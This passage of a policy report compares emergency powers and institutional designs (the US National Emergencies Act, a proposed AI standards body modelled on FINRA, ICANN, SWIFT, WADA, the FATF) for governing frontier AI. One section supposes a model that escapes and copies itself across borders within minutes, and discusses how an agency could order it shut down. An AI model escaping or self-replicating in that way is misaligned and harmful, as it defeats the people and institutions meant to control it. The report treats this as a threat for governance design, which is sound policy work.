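| Conditions on euro-crisis loans | Long crisis; deep cuts to pay and public services | Largely kept |

The account fits the UN and WHO cases well, but it fits the euro crisis less easily. From 2010 the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund made loans to Greece, Portugal and Ireland depend on detailed reforms. According to Kreuder-Sonnen, these restricted collective bargaining, protection against dismissal and access to health care. The restrictions affected far more people than the terrorist list did, yet governments amended the EU treaties in 2011 to allow a permanent rescue fund with strict conditions, and the Court of Justice upheld it in 2012. The crisis was still severe, which supports his argument about necessity. But the creditor countries had the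 money, so their power may explain the outcome just as well.

Arguments may not have been decisive in the Kadi case either. Once the Court of Justice ruled, EU governments risked having to choose between their duties to the UN and their own law. This gave the Security Council a practical reason to compromise, whichever side had the better argument. It is also hard to measure how convincing an argument was without looking at who won. The book tests the theory on only six cases, so the theory is better for identifying what to watch for than for predicting results.

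### How Congress lost its veto over emergencies

The US National Emergencies Act shows how a check can weaken while most of its wording stays the same. When Congress passed it in 1976, four emergencies were still in force, one of them from 1933. Under the Act, the president could still declare an emergency alone, but the two chambers of Congress could end it by simple majorities, without the president's agreement.

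In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress could not overturn executive decisions without giving the president a chance to veto. Congress amended the National Emergencies Act two years later. To end an emergency, it now has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Aftergood (2019) writes in *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* that, in practice, Congress needs a veto-proof majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep.

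Trump's 2019 emergency at the Mexican border tested this. Both chambers voted to end it, and he vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, but that 58 per cent majority fell short of the required two-thirds, and the emergency continued. Thirty-four senators can now keep an emergency in force by upholding a veto, whereas under Ackerman's rule 21 could end one after about six months.

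A second safeguard, regular review by Congress, has fallen into disuse. The U.S. National Emergencies Act says that each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on every emergency every six months. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2023) explains that both chambers have read this as allowing a vote if a member introduces a resolution, not as requiring one. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from POGO, a group that monitors the US government, counts more than 130 powers that a declaration makes available and more than 40 emergencies still in force, the oldest from 1979.

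Even a successful vote to end an emergency can come late. On 11 February 2026, the House voted to end one that Trump had declared more than a year earlier and used to impose tariffs on Canada. The Senate sent the resolution to a committee the next day, according to Congress Docket's *Relating to a national emergency by the President on February 1, 2025*.

An article from Temple University calls this an "exit problem": constitutions and laws specify who may declare an emergency and how, but give much less detail on how it ends. Reformers want to reverse the default so that an emergency lapses unless Congress approves it. The bill that Aftergood describes would have set the limit at 30 days. A 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress would allow 20 days on which each chamber is in session, which can span considerably more than 20 calendar days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026)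 would also require a new law for each renewal. Congress has considered such proposals since at least 2019 without adopting one, partly because a president can veto the reform as well.

### What carries over to AI

None of these systems is fast enough for the first minutes of an AI emergency. The IEA's formal trigger can take eight days, and the WHO's experts needed a week to reach agreement in 2020. A model that escaped could copy itself to another country in 15 minutes. An AI agency would need a duty officer who could stop a model at once, using a trigger its members had agreed beforehand. Members would have to vote afterwards, as in Ackerman's plan, but within hours. The officer's order might last 24 hours. A simple majority of members could extend it for a week, 60 per cent could extend it for a month, and 80 per cent would be needed after that.

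During those 24 hours, the IEA's rule would suit an AI agency well. The order would stand unless members voted against it, so a deadlock would leave the model off, which would do little harm for a day. After that, Ackerman's rule is safer because the order would lapse unless enough members voted to keep it, and users would eventually get the model back if the agency deadlocked.

However, letting emergency powers expire is riskier in an AI emergency than in most others. An epidemic usually subsides, but a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after 30 days. A sunset clause therefore works only if the agency can use the time to repair the model or move the case to an ordinary licensing procedure. Otherwise members would have to choose between releasing a dangerous model and renewing the emergency indefinitely, as American presidents do with national emergencies.

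The oil system can also work with partial cooperation, which may not be enough for AI. By mid-November 2026, IEA members had delivered 82 per cent of the oil they had pledged, and every barrel helped. If an agency stopped 82 per cent of the copies of an escaped model, the remaining copies could still spread. Members of a compute agency could keep their own machines, as IEA members keep their own oil, but only if the law already required operators to obey the agency's order. A national approval process like Germany's would take far too long.

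In an AI agency, five votes would be especially likely to rest on one report, because only the developer may have the full records of what its model did, and other governments may have to rely on an American intelligence assessment. The agency could give two evaluators separate access to the model and require each to report before seeing the other's results. That would be difficult within an hour but feasible before the first renewal.

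The Kadi judgment offers a workable approach to secret evidence. Publishing details of a weakness could help attackers, so the agency could show those details only to the developer and a judge with security clearance, and give the public a summary. It could publish the rest once the developer had fixed the weakness. If the agency refused to show the judge its evidence, the judge would have to rule on the order without it. An ombudsperson could hear complaints from foreign customers but would have to resolve them in days rather than months.

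Compensation could make developers more willing to report problems. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly announced a new Covid variant, Omicron, and in response other countries banned flights from southern Africa. A developer that expects to lose its product for weeks after reporting an escape has a similar reason to stay silent. But at the $100 million a day assumed earlier, full compensation for 18 days would cost $1.8 billion, so a fund might have to cover only direct losses from orders that proved unjustified. Paying a developer whose negligence caused the emergency would also reward carelessness.

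If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, an AI emergency power is most likely to become permanent after it has worked once. The burden would fall mainly on a few companies, which attract less sympathy than people whose bank accounts have been frozen without a hearing. If the evidence stayed secret, opponents would also struggle to show that the danger had passed. A conspicuous false alarm would make the power less likely to become permanent, and the agency might lose powers it needed later, as the WHO did after swine flu.

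His work also suggests that an international agency would hesitate to act against its strongest members. The WHO confronted China in 2003, but it only issued advice, and the other major powers benefited. An order to shut down a leading American model would be binding and could cost the United States billions. The agency could issue it quickly if Washington agreed. If Washington objected, the outcome would depend less on the weighted votes and deadlines than on whether the people running the American data centres obeyed the agency or their own government.

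## What registration in one country means for an independent body

An organisation that rents an office, hires staff or signs contracts needs legal standing somewhere. Most get it by registering in one country, their home state, whose courts and officials can then give them orders. An AI agency registered in California would have to obey a Californian judge even if thirty governments appointed its board. How much power the home state has depends on the agency's legal form and on any privileges that state has granted. The choice of home state and legal form became a practical question in 2026, when Google, OpenAI and Anthropic started to plan a standards body, an organisation that writes and may test technical rules but is not a government regulator.

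### Four legal forms

| Legal form | How it comes into being | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation | Governments sign and ratify an agreement | IAEA, CERN | Slow to set up, and companies normally cannot be members |
| Private association or foundation | Founders adopt statutes under national law | FIFA, which governs world football | Local courts and police have full power over it |
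| Non-profit company | Founders file papers with a state | FINRA and ICANN in the United States | Local courts and police have full power over it |
| Private body with privileges from its host | Founders register it, then the host government grants the privileges | Gavi, the Global Fund | The privileges apply only in countries that grant them |

A treaty organisation has its own standing in international law, so its host country cannot dissolve it or rewrite its rules alone. This protection takes time to obtain. CERN's founders signed its convention in July 1953, and it took effect almost 15 months later, once enough countries had ratified it.

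Private bodies are much quicker to set up, and companies can join them. A Swiss association needs little more than written statutes. A Swiss foundation has no members. It holds assets for a set purpose, and a public authority checks that the board spends them on that purpose. In the United States the usual form is a non-profit company, whose directors answer to the state attorney general if they misuse the company's assets.

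Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poorer countries, and the Global Fund, whose voting rule the Frontier AI Collaborative might copy, are both Swiss foundations with privileges that usually belong to intergovernmental organisations. Switzerland granted these privileges to the Global Fund in 2004 and to Gavi in 2009. Gavi's status rests on the Host State Act, which took effect in 2008. The law lets the Swiss government give a private body immunity from Swiss courts, tax exemptions and easier entry for its staff if it qualifies as an "international institution". To qualify, the body must have a structure like that of an intergovernmental organisation, do work that governments or such organisations normally do, and be recognised internationally, for example through a treaty or a joint declaration by several states.

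A standards body run by three American companies would probably fail these tests. It would have a better chance if the governments that signed Stubb and Støre's call endorsed it in a declaration and took seats on its board. Any Swiss privileges would still not protect it abroad. The Global Fund, for example, needed a separate order from President George W. Bush in 2006 to get immunity in the United States.

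### The home state's levers

A non-profit's charter states its purpose, and the home state can hold its directors to that purpose. OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025 only after the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to oppose the plan. Both obtained commitments on safety in return. An attorney general could intervene in the same way if a charitable AI standards body began to favour the companies that funded it.

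Courts can order a body to pay damages, stop an activity or hand over documents. An order for documents would be the most sensitive for an AI evaluator, because its documents would describe the weaknesses of unreleased models. In May 2015 Swiss police arrested several football officials in Zurich at the request of the United States, and Swiss prosecutors seized records at FIFA's headquarters for their own investigation.

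The tax authorities can withdraw a non-profit's exemption. The body then owes tax on its surplus, and its donors usually lose their deductions. This would hurt a body that relied on donations more than one that charged AI companies fees, because companies can generally deduct fees as a business expense anyway.

Competition law matters because a standards body brings rivals together to make rules. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to vote at the annual meeting of the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopt as law. The meeting rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the largest of the steel conduit makers from liability. AI companies that sell access to their models could face a similar lawsuit if they used a standards body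 to keep out downloadable models.

Sanctions forbid dealings with named people, companies or countries. An American standards body could not test a model for a sanctioned developer without a licence from the US Treasury. Export controls similarly restrict transfers of technology. When the United States restricted exports to the Chinese company Huawei in May 2019, the IEEE, an engineering association based in New York, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. RISC-V, an organisation that maintains a free standard for designing chips, moved its registration from Delaware to Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared such restrictions. Its American members still had to obey US law.

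Export controls would fit an AI evaluator better than they fitted Anthropic's customers in June 2026, because the evaluator's staff might handle model weights directly. Each foreign employee of an American evaluator could then need a licence.

The home state also decides who may enter. In 1988 the US government refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who was due to address the UN General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva. An AI agency could also move a meeting abroad, but inspectors who were refused visas could not enter a data centre in the home state.

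### What immunity removes and who bears the cost

| Lever | What immunity changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | The host cannot rewrite a treaty organisation's rules alone | A private foundation still exists under the host's law |
| Courts and documents | The host cannot search the premises or enforce a court order | The body can waive its immunity |
| Tax | The host gives up most taxes | Staff may owe tax in other countries |
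| Competition law | Competitors usually cannot sue the body | They can still sue the companies that belong to it |
| Sanctions and export controls | The host may promise exemptions | Other countries can still restrict suppliers and staff |
| Visas | The host promises to admit staff and delegates | It may break the promise, as in Arafat's case |

Countries other than the host can put severe pressure on an independent body. The International Criminal Court is a treaty organisation in The Hague with immunity from Dutch courts. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions against its officials, although the United States has never joined the court. The sanctions came to cover the prosecutor and several judges, and Americans and American companies may not provide services to them. An AI agency in Geneva that rented its computers from American cloud companies would be vulnerable to the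 same measure.

Immunity leaves the people harmed by an organisation's mistakes to bear the losses themselves. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and nearly 10,000 people died in the epidemic. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the UN's immunity barred the victims' claims. The UN apologised later that year and announced a $400 million programme, but raised only a small part of the money.

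*Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) narrowed this protection in the United States. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power station in the Indian state of Gujarat. Budha Ismail Jam and other local people, many of them farmers and fishermen, sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters. They argued that the plant polluted their air, land and water, and that the IFC had failed to enforce the environmental conditions of its loan.

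The case depended on the meaning of one phrase in a 1945 law, which gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete when the law was passed, but in 1976 Congress allowed lawsuits against foreign governments over their commercial activities. The Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one that the immunity of international organisations had narrowed in the same way.

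The IFC objected that the ruling would leave it with hardly any immunity, because all its work consists of lending to companies. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, also feared that lawsuits would hinder organisations' work. The majority replied that an organisation's founding treaty can give it wider immunity, and that a lawsuit must concern commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. The lower courts dismissed Jam's case on that last condition because they found it was essentially about conduct in India, and in 2022 the Supreme Court declined to hear it again.

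If an AI agency with this type of immunity rented out computing time in the United States, a customer could probably sue it for breach of contract, because renting out machines is a commercial activity. If a hospital lost a model through a mistaken emergency order, its lawsuit would probably fail, because ordering a shutdown is closer to what a government does. The agency could partly remedy this by agreeing in advance to binding arbitration over compensation, while keeping its immunity from court orders that would reverse its decisions. Swiss agreements with international bodies commonly require something similar for contract disputes.

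### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

The current AI proposals start from an ordinary American private body without immunity. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, called on the United States to establish a federally supervised standards body. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

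The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier-class. Better training methods would not erode such a threshold, but nobody can apply a benchmark until the model exists. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier-class models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, such models from any country would have to pass them before release in the US market. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on tests that affect national security. The industry would provide most of its funding.

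Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers "if deemed necessary". He does not say who would decide this, what would trigger a slowdown or how long it would last. This emergency power is therefore much vaguer than those in the bills before Congress.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so, according to TechCentral, a South African technology site. Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that he, Altman and Hassabis all wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

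TechCentral points out that the proposal leaves the Commerce Department's export powers untouched and gives African governments no voice in an organisation that would help decide which models reach their countries. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let a body funded by American industry judge international standards. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

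### How FINRA works

Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit company registered in Delaware that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, mainly through fees. Its power comes from federal law, which requires almost every broker who deals with the public to belong to a registered association. FINRA is the only such association, so a firm that dislikes its rules cannot leave and carry on trading.

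FINRA can inspect a firm's records, demand testimony, impose fines, and suspend or expel firms and individual brokers. It cannot send anyone to prison, but someone it expels can no longer do business as a broker. In June 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty up to then.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA in several ways:

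- It has to approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect, and it can change them.
- It inspects FINRA's work.
- It hears appeals against penalties and can reduce or cancel them. The firm can then go to a federal appeals court.
- It can remove FINRA's directors for serious failures, or withdraw its registration.

Approval can take months. WilmerHale's *SEC Approves FINRA's New "Outside Activities" Rule* (2026) describes a rule on brokers' outside work that FINRA proposed in January and the SEC approved on 15 September. Hassabis wants the AI tests updated perhaps every quarter, so a new test that took as long to approve would be out of date before it took effect. A federal supervisor would therefore have to approve the method for choosing tests and leave the individual tests to the standards body.

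FINRA's emergency powers also have a constitutional limit. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The judges thought the Constitution probably bars a private body from putting a company out of business without a government check. If Congress gave a private AI body the power to order models offline, a federal official would probably have to be available to review each order, possibly within hours.

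A president could put pressure on an AI standards body through the federal agency that supervises it, even without formal power over the body itself. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, explains that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, the president can dismiss the heads of the SEC and every other federal agency except the Federal Reserve.

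### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Trump administration considered a federal version, as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in the plan. Fortune (2026) relays a report that the SEC would oversee the body, while Gadinis describes a Treasury plan under which it would report to a Treasury official. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the plan stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration.

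The companies then went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited people familiar with the plan as saying that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). By early December, the companies had not announced a launch, a board or a place of registration.

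Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest account of what SAFA would do. It would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, decide what qualifications auditors need, and define how companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. Members of the working group disagree about whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some want it to because they think CAISI, the government's testing centre, has too few resources.

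| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Fees from member firms | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who serve the public | Voluntary at first | Three founders; nobody has to join |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Failed models eventually barred from the US market | Not set out |
| Government supervisor | SEC | A federal agency | None |
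| Board | Public members outnumber industry | Independent majority, according to TechCentral | Not announced |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | Not specified | Not announced |

Compulsory membership is the most important feature that SAFA lacks. FINRA can fine Robinhood because Robinhood needs its membership to do business. If SAFA criticised one of its founders, that company could leave and keep selling its models. With three equal contributors, one departure would also cost SAFA a third of its income, whereas FINRA would lose very little if an ordinary member firm left.

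The lack of a supervisor matters for competition law as well as for public trust. In 1975 the Supreme Court exempted the fixed commissions of New York stockbrokers from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. A slowdown agreed by competing AI companies would have no such protection if no agency supervised it. According to The Straits Times, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the government of its work can limit the damages it may have to pay, but the law does not protect the companies that take part.

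SAFA's independence would also depend on whom it appointed. Asianet Newsable's list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the subject well, but they could have conflicts of interest, because SAFA would decide which evaluators qualify and set rules for OpenAI.

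The Council on Foreign Relations would use only neutral, non-industry funds to pay for defining a safe model, and would have companies pay for shared testing equipment. Gadinis prefers the example of international accounting standards. The board that writes them began in 1973 as a group of professional bodies, and since 2001 its members have worked full time and been paid by a foundation they do not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards, although the foundation is registered in Delaware and the United States has never adopted them for its own companies.

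The companies have meanwhile made weaker promises. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and oversight by a board committee, and to meet regularly about standards. The accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Meta, xAI and Nvidia might find it convenient to use SAFA for that work, but they have no obligation to join.

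If the founders register SAFA in the United States, the federal government will have all the means of influence described above, even without a formal role in SAFA. Registration in Switzerland would put the charter and tax status under Swiss law but change little else, because the founders, their models and most of their chips would still be subject to American law.

### ICANN after the US contract ended

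The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit company since 1998, became independent of the US government while staying in the United States. ICANN decides which organisations run internet domains such as .org, and it manages the root zone, the central list that computers use to find those domains. Until 2016 it managed this list under a contract with the US Commerce Department. An agency of the department checked that ICANN had followed its procedures before each change, and the American company Verisign then published the new list.

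Other governments had long objected to this arrangement, and they objected more strongly after 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental organisation took its place. Engineers, companies, governments and users' groups spent the next two years working out a replacement. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but on 30 September 2016 a federal judge in Texas refused to block it, and the contract expired that night.

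Since then, ICANN has answered to five groups, which it calls the Empowered Community. They represent regional registries of internet addresses, managers of national domains, organisations concerned with general domains such as .com, ordinary users, and governments. Together they can reject ICANN's budget, block changes to its bylaws and remove its directors. At least four of the five must agree to dismiss the entire board. Governments therefore cannot control ICANN by themselves, and the United States is only one of many in their group.

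If ICANN's board ignored the Community, the Community could take the board to an independent panel and, if necessary, ask a Californian court to enforce the panel's decision. Participants from other countries therefore depend on American judges to protect their rights against ICANN. This was a reason to keep ICANN in California, where the law on members' and directors' powers was well established.

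US officials also kept legal power over ICANN. In 2019 the non-profit that runs .org agreed to be sold to a private equity firm, Ethos Capital, for more than $1.1 billion. The sale needed ICANN's consent. California's attorney general, who supervised ICANN as a charity, demanded documents from it in January 2020 and urged it in April to refuse. ICANN's board refused two weeks later. The board gave its own reasons, and many charities also opposed the sale, but the board knew the attorney general's view when it decided.

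American sanctions also apply to ICANN. It may need a Treasury licence to serve people or organisations in sanctioned countries, which the Treasury can refuse. American courts can also hear claims to domains. Victims of terrorist attacks who had won damages against Iran tried to seize its national domain, .ir, through ICANN. An appeals court in Washington refused in August 2016 because the seizure would have harmed everyone else who used the domain. A different court might have decided otherwise, and Iran had no say in where the case was heard.

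ICANN can enforce its rules because a domain missing from the root zone is practically unreachable. SAFA would control nothing that its members need as badly. An agency in charge of pooled compute would have that kind of leverage, since it could cut off a developer's machines, but its home state would also have more to gain from influencing it. Giving up influence over the most capable AI models would be a much larger concession for the US government than the one it made in 2016, when it gave up a procedural check on the root zone.

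## How other countries could supervise a body registered in one of them

ICANN's foreign participants depend on Californian judges, and the foreign users of an American AI body would be similarly dependent. Other governments could still supervise such a body without moving it abroad. There are four existing models for this, all of which have been through serious disputes. Central banks supervise the payment network SWIFT through a lead overseer, an authority in the home state that acts on behalf of several countries. Market regulators approve the people in charge of international accounting standards. Governments share the board of the World Anti-Doping Agency with sports officials, and the Financial Action Task Force reviews whole countries.

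### SWIFT has a lead overseer but no outside veto

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 financial institutions. It holds no money, but a bank without it struggles to pay anyone abroad. The member banks own SWIFT and elect its board of 25. The countries whose banks use the network most can propose the most directors.

The National Bank of Belgium leads the supervision of SWIFT and shares it with the other central banks of the Group of Ten, including the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan. They see SWIFT's plans, security reviews and audit findings. Since 2012 a wider forum has also included central banks from countries such as China and India. None of the central banks appoints directors or can overturn a board decision. They have relied mainly on persuasion, which works because the banks that own SWIFT also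 depend on central banks. Users pay for the network, and each central bank pays its own staff.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury ordered SWIFT to hand over payment data from its computer centre in Virginia, which held copies of messages from the whole network. SWIFT told its overseers in 2002. They considered the matter outside their job, which was financial stability, and kept it confidential. European data protection authorities found out in June 2006, when American newspapers published the story.

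SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it no longer stored messages between European banks in the United States. This move gave the Europeans more influence than they had ever had as overseers, because the Treasury now needed their consent to obtain those messages. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 but accepted a second, which took effect in August. Under it, the EU police agency Europol checks each American request, and an EU official posted at the Treasury can block individual searches.

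In disputes over sanctions, too, politicians rather than the overseers decided who could use SWIFT, while the Belgian central bank continued to supervise the network's reliability. In March 2012 the EU forbade SWIFT to serve the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after the nuclear agreement with Iran. When the United States restored its own sanctions in November 2018, the EU forbade European companies to comply with them, but SWIFT still suspended several Iranian banks. SWIFT said it did so to protect the stability of the financial system. It did not mention the American sanctions, but the US government had threatened to penalise it. In 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT to cut off seven Russian banks, and later Sberbank, Russia's largest bank.

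### Approving the people who write accounting standards

The IFRS Foundation, the Delaware-registered body behind the international accounting standards, keeps governments further from its decisions. Its trustees appoint the board that writes the standards. A Monitoring Board of market authorities, including the European Commission, the SEC, and regulators or ministries from Japan, China and Brazil, approves the trustees. The Monitoring Board can ask the standard-setters to look at a problem, but it cannot write or veto a standard. The standard-setters debate in public and publish their drafts. The foundation's money comes from governments, industry levies, accounting firms, and sales of publications and licences.

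Governments created the Monitoring Board in 2009, shortly after a dispute had shown that the standard-setters were vulnerable to political pressure. In October 2008 European banks wanted to stop valuing some assets at collapsing market prices, and the European Commission threatened to change the rule for Europe on its own. The standard-setters amended it on 13 October without public consultation, and the EU adopted the new version two days later. The EU had no formal veto over the standard, but it could refuse to use it, which would have greatly reduced the standard's value.

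The United States has similar leverage through its stock exchanges. It lets foreign companies listed there report under the international standards without reconciling their accounts to American rules. In September 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, warned that the commission might reconsider this if the standard-setters did not have stable funding.

### Governments and sports officials on one board

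The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is a Swiss foundation with its headquarters in Montreal. Governments and the Olympic movement hold equal numbers of seats on its board and each pay half of its budget. Sports federations and national testing agencies sign its code. Governments could not easily sign a private body's code, so in 2005 they adopted a UNESCO convention, since joined by more than 190 countries, that commits them to the code's principles. WADA can therefore revise the code without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

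WADA can demand records from the testing agencies. In 2018 it readmitted Russia's agency on condition that it hand over the data from a Moscow laboratory. The data arrived in January 2019. Investigators compared it with an earlier copy from a whistleblower and found that someone had deleted and altered results. WADA imposed four years of sanctions on Russia, which the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne later reduced to two. An AI inspector who received a log only after an incident could also be given an altered one, so a second body would have to keep its own copy from the start.

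The court can overrule WADA. During the Olympic Games, a special division of the court aims to decide cases within 24 hours, because athletes gain very little from winning an appeal after their race.

The dispute with the United States concerned 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive for a banned heart drug in early 2021. China's testing agency blamed contaminated food, and WADA did not appeal. When the case became public in 2024, American officials accused WADA of failing to investigate properly, but a Swiss prosecutor appointed by WADA found no favouritism towards China. In January 2025 the US government withheld its 2024 dues of about $3.6 million, the largest contribution from any government but less than a tenth of WADA's budget. Under WADA's rules, the American official on its executive committee then lost his seat.

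WADA kept working, partly because no single country pays for much of it. The International Olympic Committee also had leverage over the United States. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Salt Lake City in July 2024, it reserved the right to withdraw them if the United States did not respect WADA's authority.

### Reviewing countries instead of companies

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, points out in a Foreign Affairs article of 3 December (Trager 2026) that the G7 created the FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, without a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

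In a Financial Action Task Force (FATF) review, officials from other countries visit the country under review, study its laws and question its regulators. The FATF publishes their ratings but does not inspect banks. Its member governments choose the president, adopt the reports by consensus and pay for the secretariat. A country can dispute a draft but cannot appeal to a court.

A country with serious failings goes on a "grey list" or, in the worst cases, a "black list". Members must apply stricter checks to business with blacklisted countries. Banks often go further than the rules require, because a mistake could bring billions in fines and cut off their access to dollars. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that capital inflows fall by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average when a country is put on the grey list.

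This pressure works less well against powerful countries. In 2016 FATF reviewers gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on who really owns a company. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the rating. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted all domestic companies from that requirement. The FATF has never put the United States on either list. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but it has not done so because that would need a consensus.

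| Arrangement | Who appoints | Who sees the records | Who can overrule | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Member banks elect the board | Belgian central bank and its partners | No overseer; EU and Belgian law bind it | Users |
| IFRS Foundation | Trustees, whom the Monitoring Board approves | The public, for drafts and debates | Nobody, but each country can refuse a standard | Governments, levies, firms, sales |
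| WADA | Governments and sport, half each | WADA, from those who signed its code | Court of Arbitration for Sport | Governments and sport, half each |
| FATF | Member governments | Reviewers from other countries | The members, by consensus | Member governments |

### Certifying countries for AI safety

Trager wants a body like the Financial Action Task Force for AI. Member countries would agree on safety standards and write them into their own laws. They might have to ban models that pose serious biological risks, make companies accept outside evaluation, and ensure that AI systems develop their successors only under strict supervision by people who can stop them. The body would certify countries that met the standards and name those that did not. It would receive data from the firms that supply frontier developers with computing power and, by agreement, from the developers themselves, but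 it would not send inspectors into companies.

Certified countries would trade AI technology only with each other. They could refuse AI products whose supply chains ran through a poorly regulated country, and could stop selling it chips, cloud services and advanced models. In Trager's examples, the Netherlands could withhold chip-printing machines, Germany optical equipment, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials for making chips. He thinks the body could start within months, and that the United States and China would probably join if their trading partners did.

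The idea goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which called the body the International AI Organization. Trade sanctions have the weakness that every country hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. To deal with this, the paper proposed that a country could keep its own certificate only if its law already required it to restrict trade with uncertified countries. Enforcement normally requires governments to act together, but under this plan they would have to act together to avoid it.

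Under the 2023 plan, the organisation's board would include technical experts, civil society, and countries with and without frontier developers. National regulators would deal with the companies, partly because countries with leading laboratories fear that foreign inspectors would take secrets home. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies for it. Military and intelligence systems would stay outside the scheme, which is a large gap if a government runs its most capable models itself.

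Trager argues that it would be easy to check whether a country had adopted the standards, because laws are public. But a government can satisfy reviewers and later exempt most companies, as the United States did with its ownership rules. Since 2013, the FATF has rated how well laws work in practice, and an AI body would have to do the same. Its reviewers would need to know how many incidents companies had reported and how often the regulator had acted.

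The trade restrictions would also take effect slowly. If the Netherlands and Taiwan stopped supplying the United States, American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI compute, would keep running on the chips they already had. The restrictions could slow the next generation of models but not stop a model that was already running. Certification therefore suits long-running problems, such as a country that never makes its developers report incidents. The suppliers would also lose their biggest customers.

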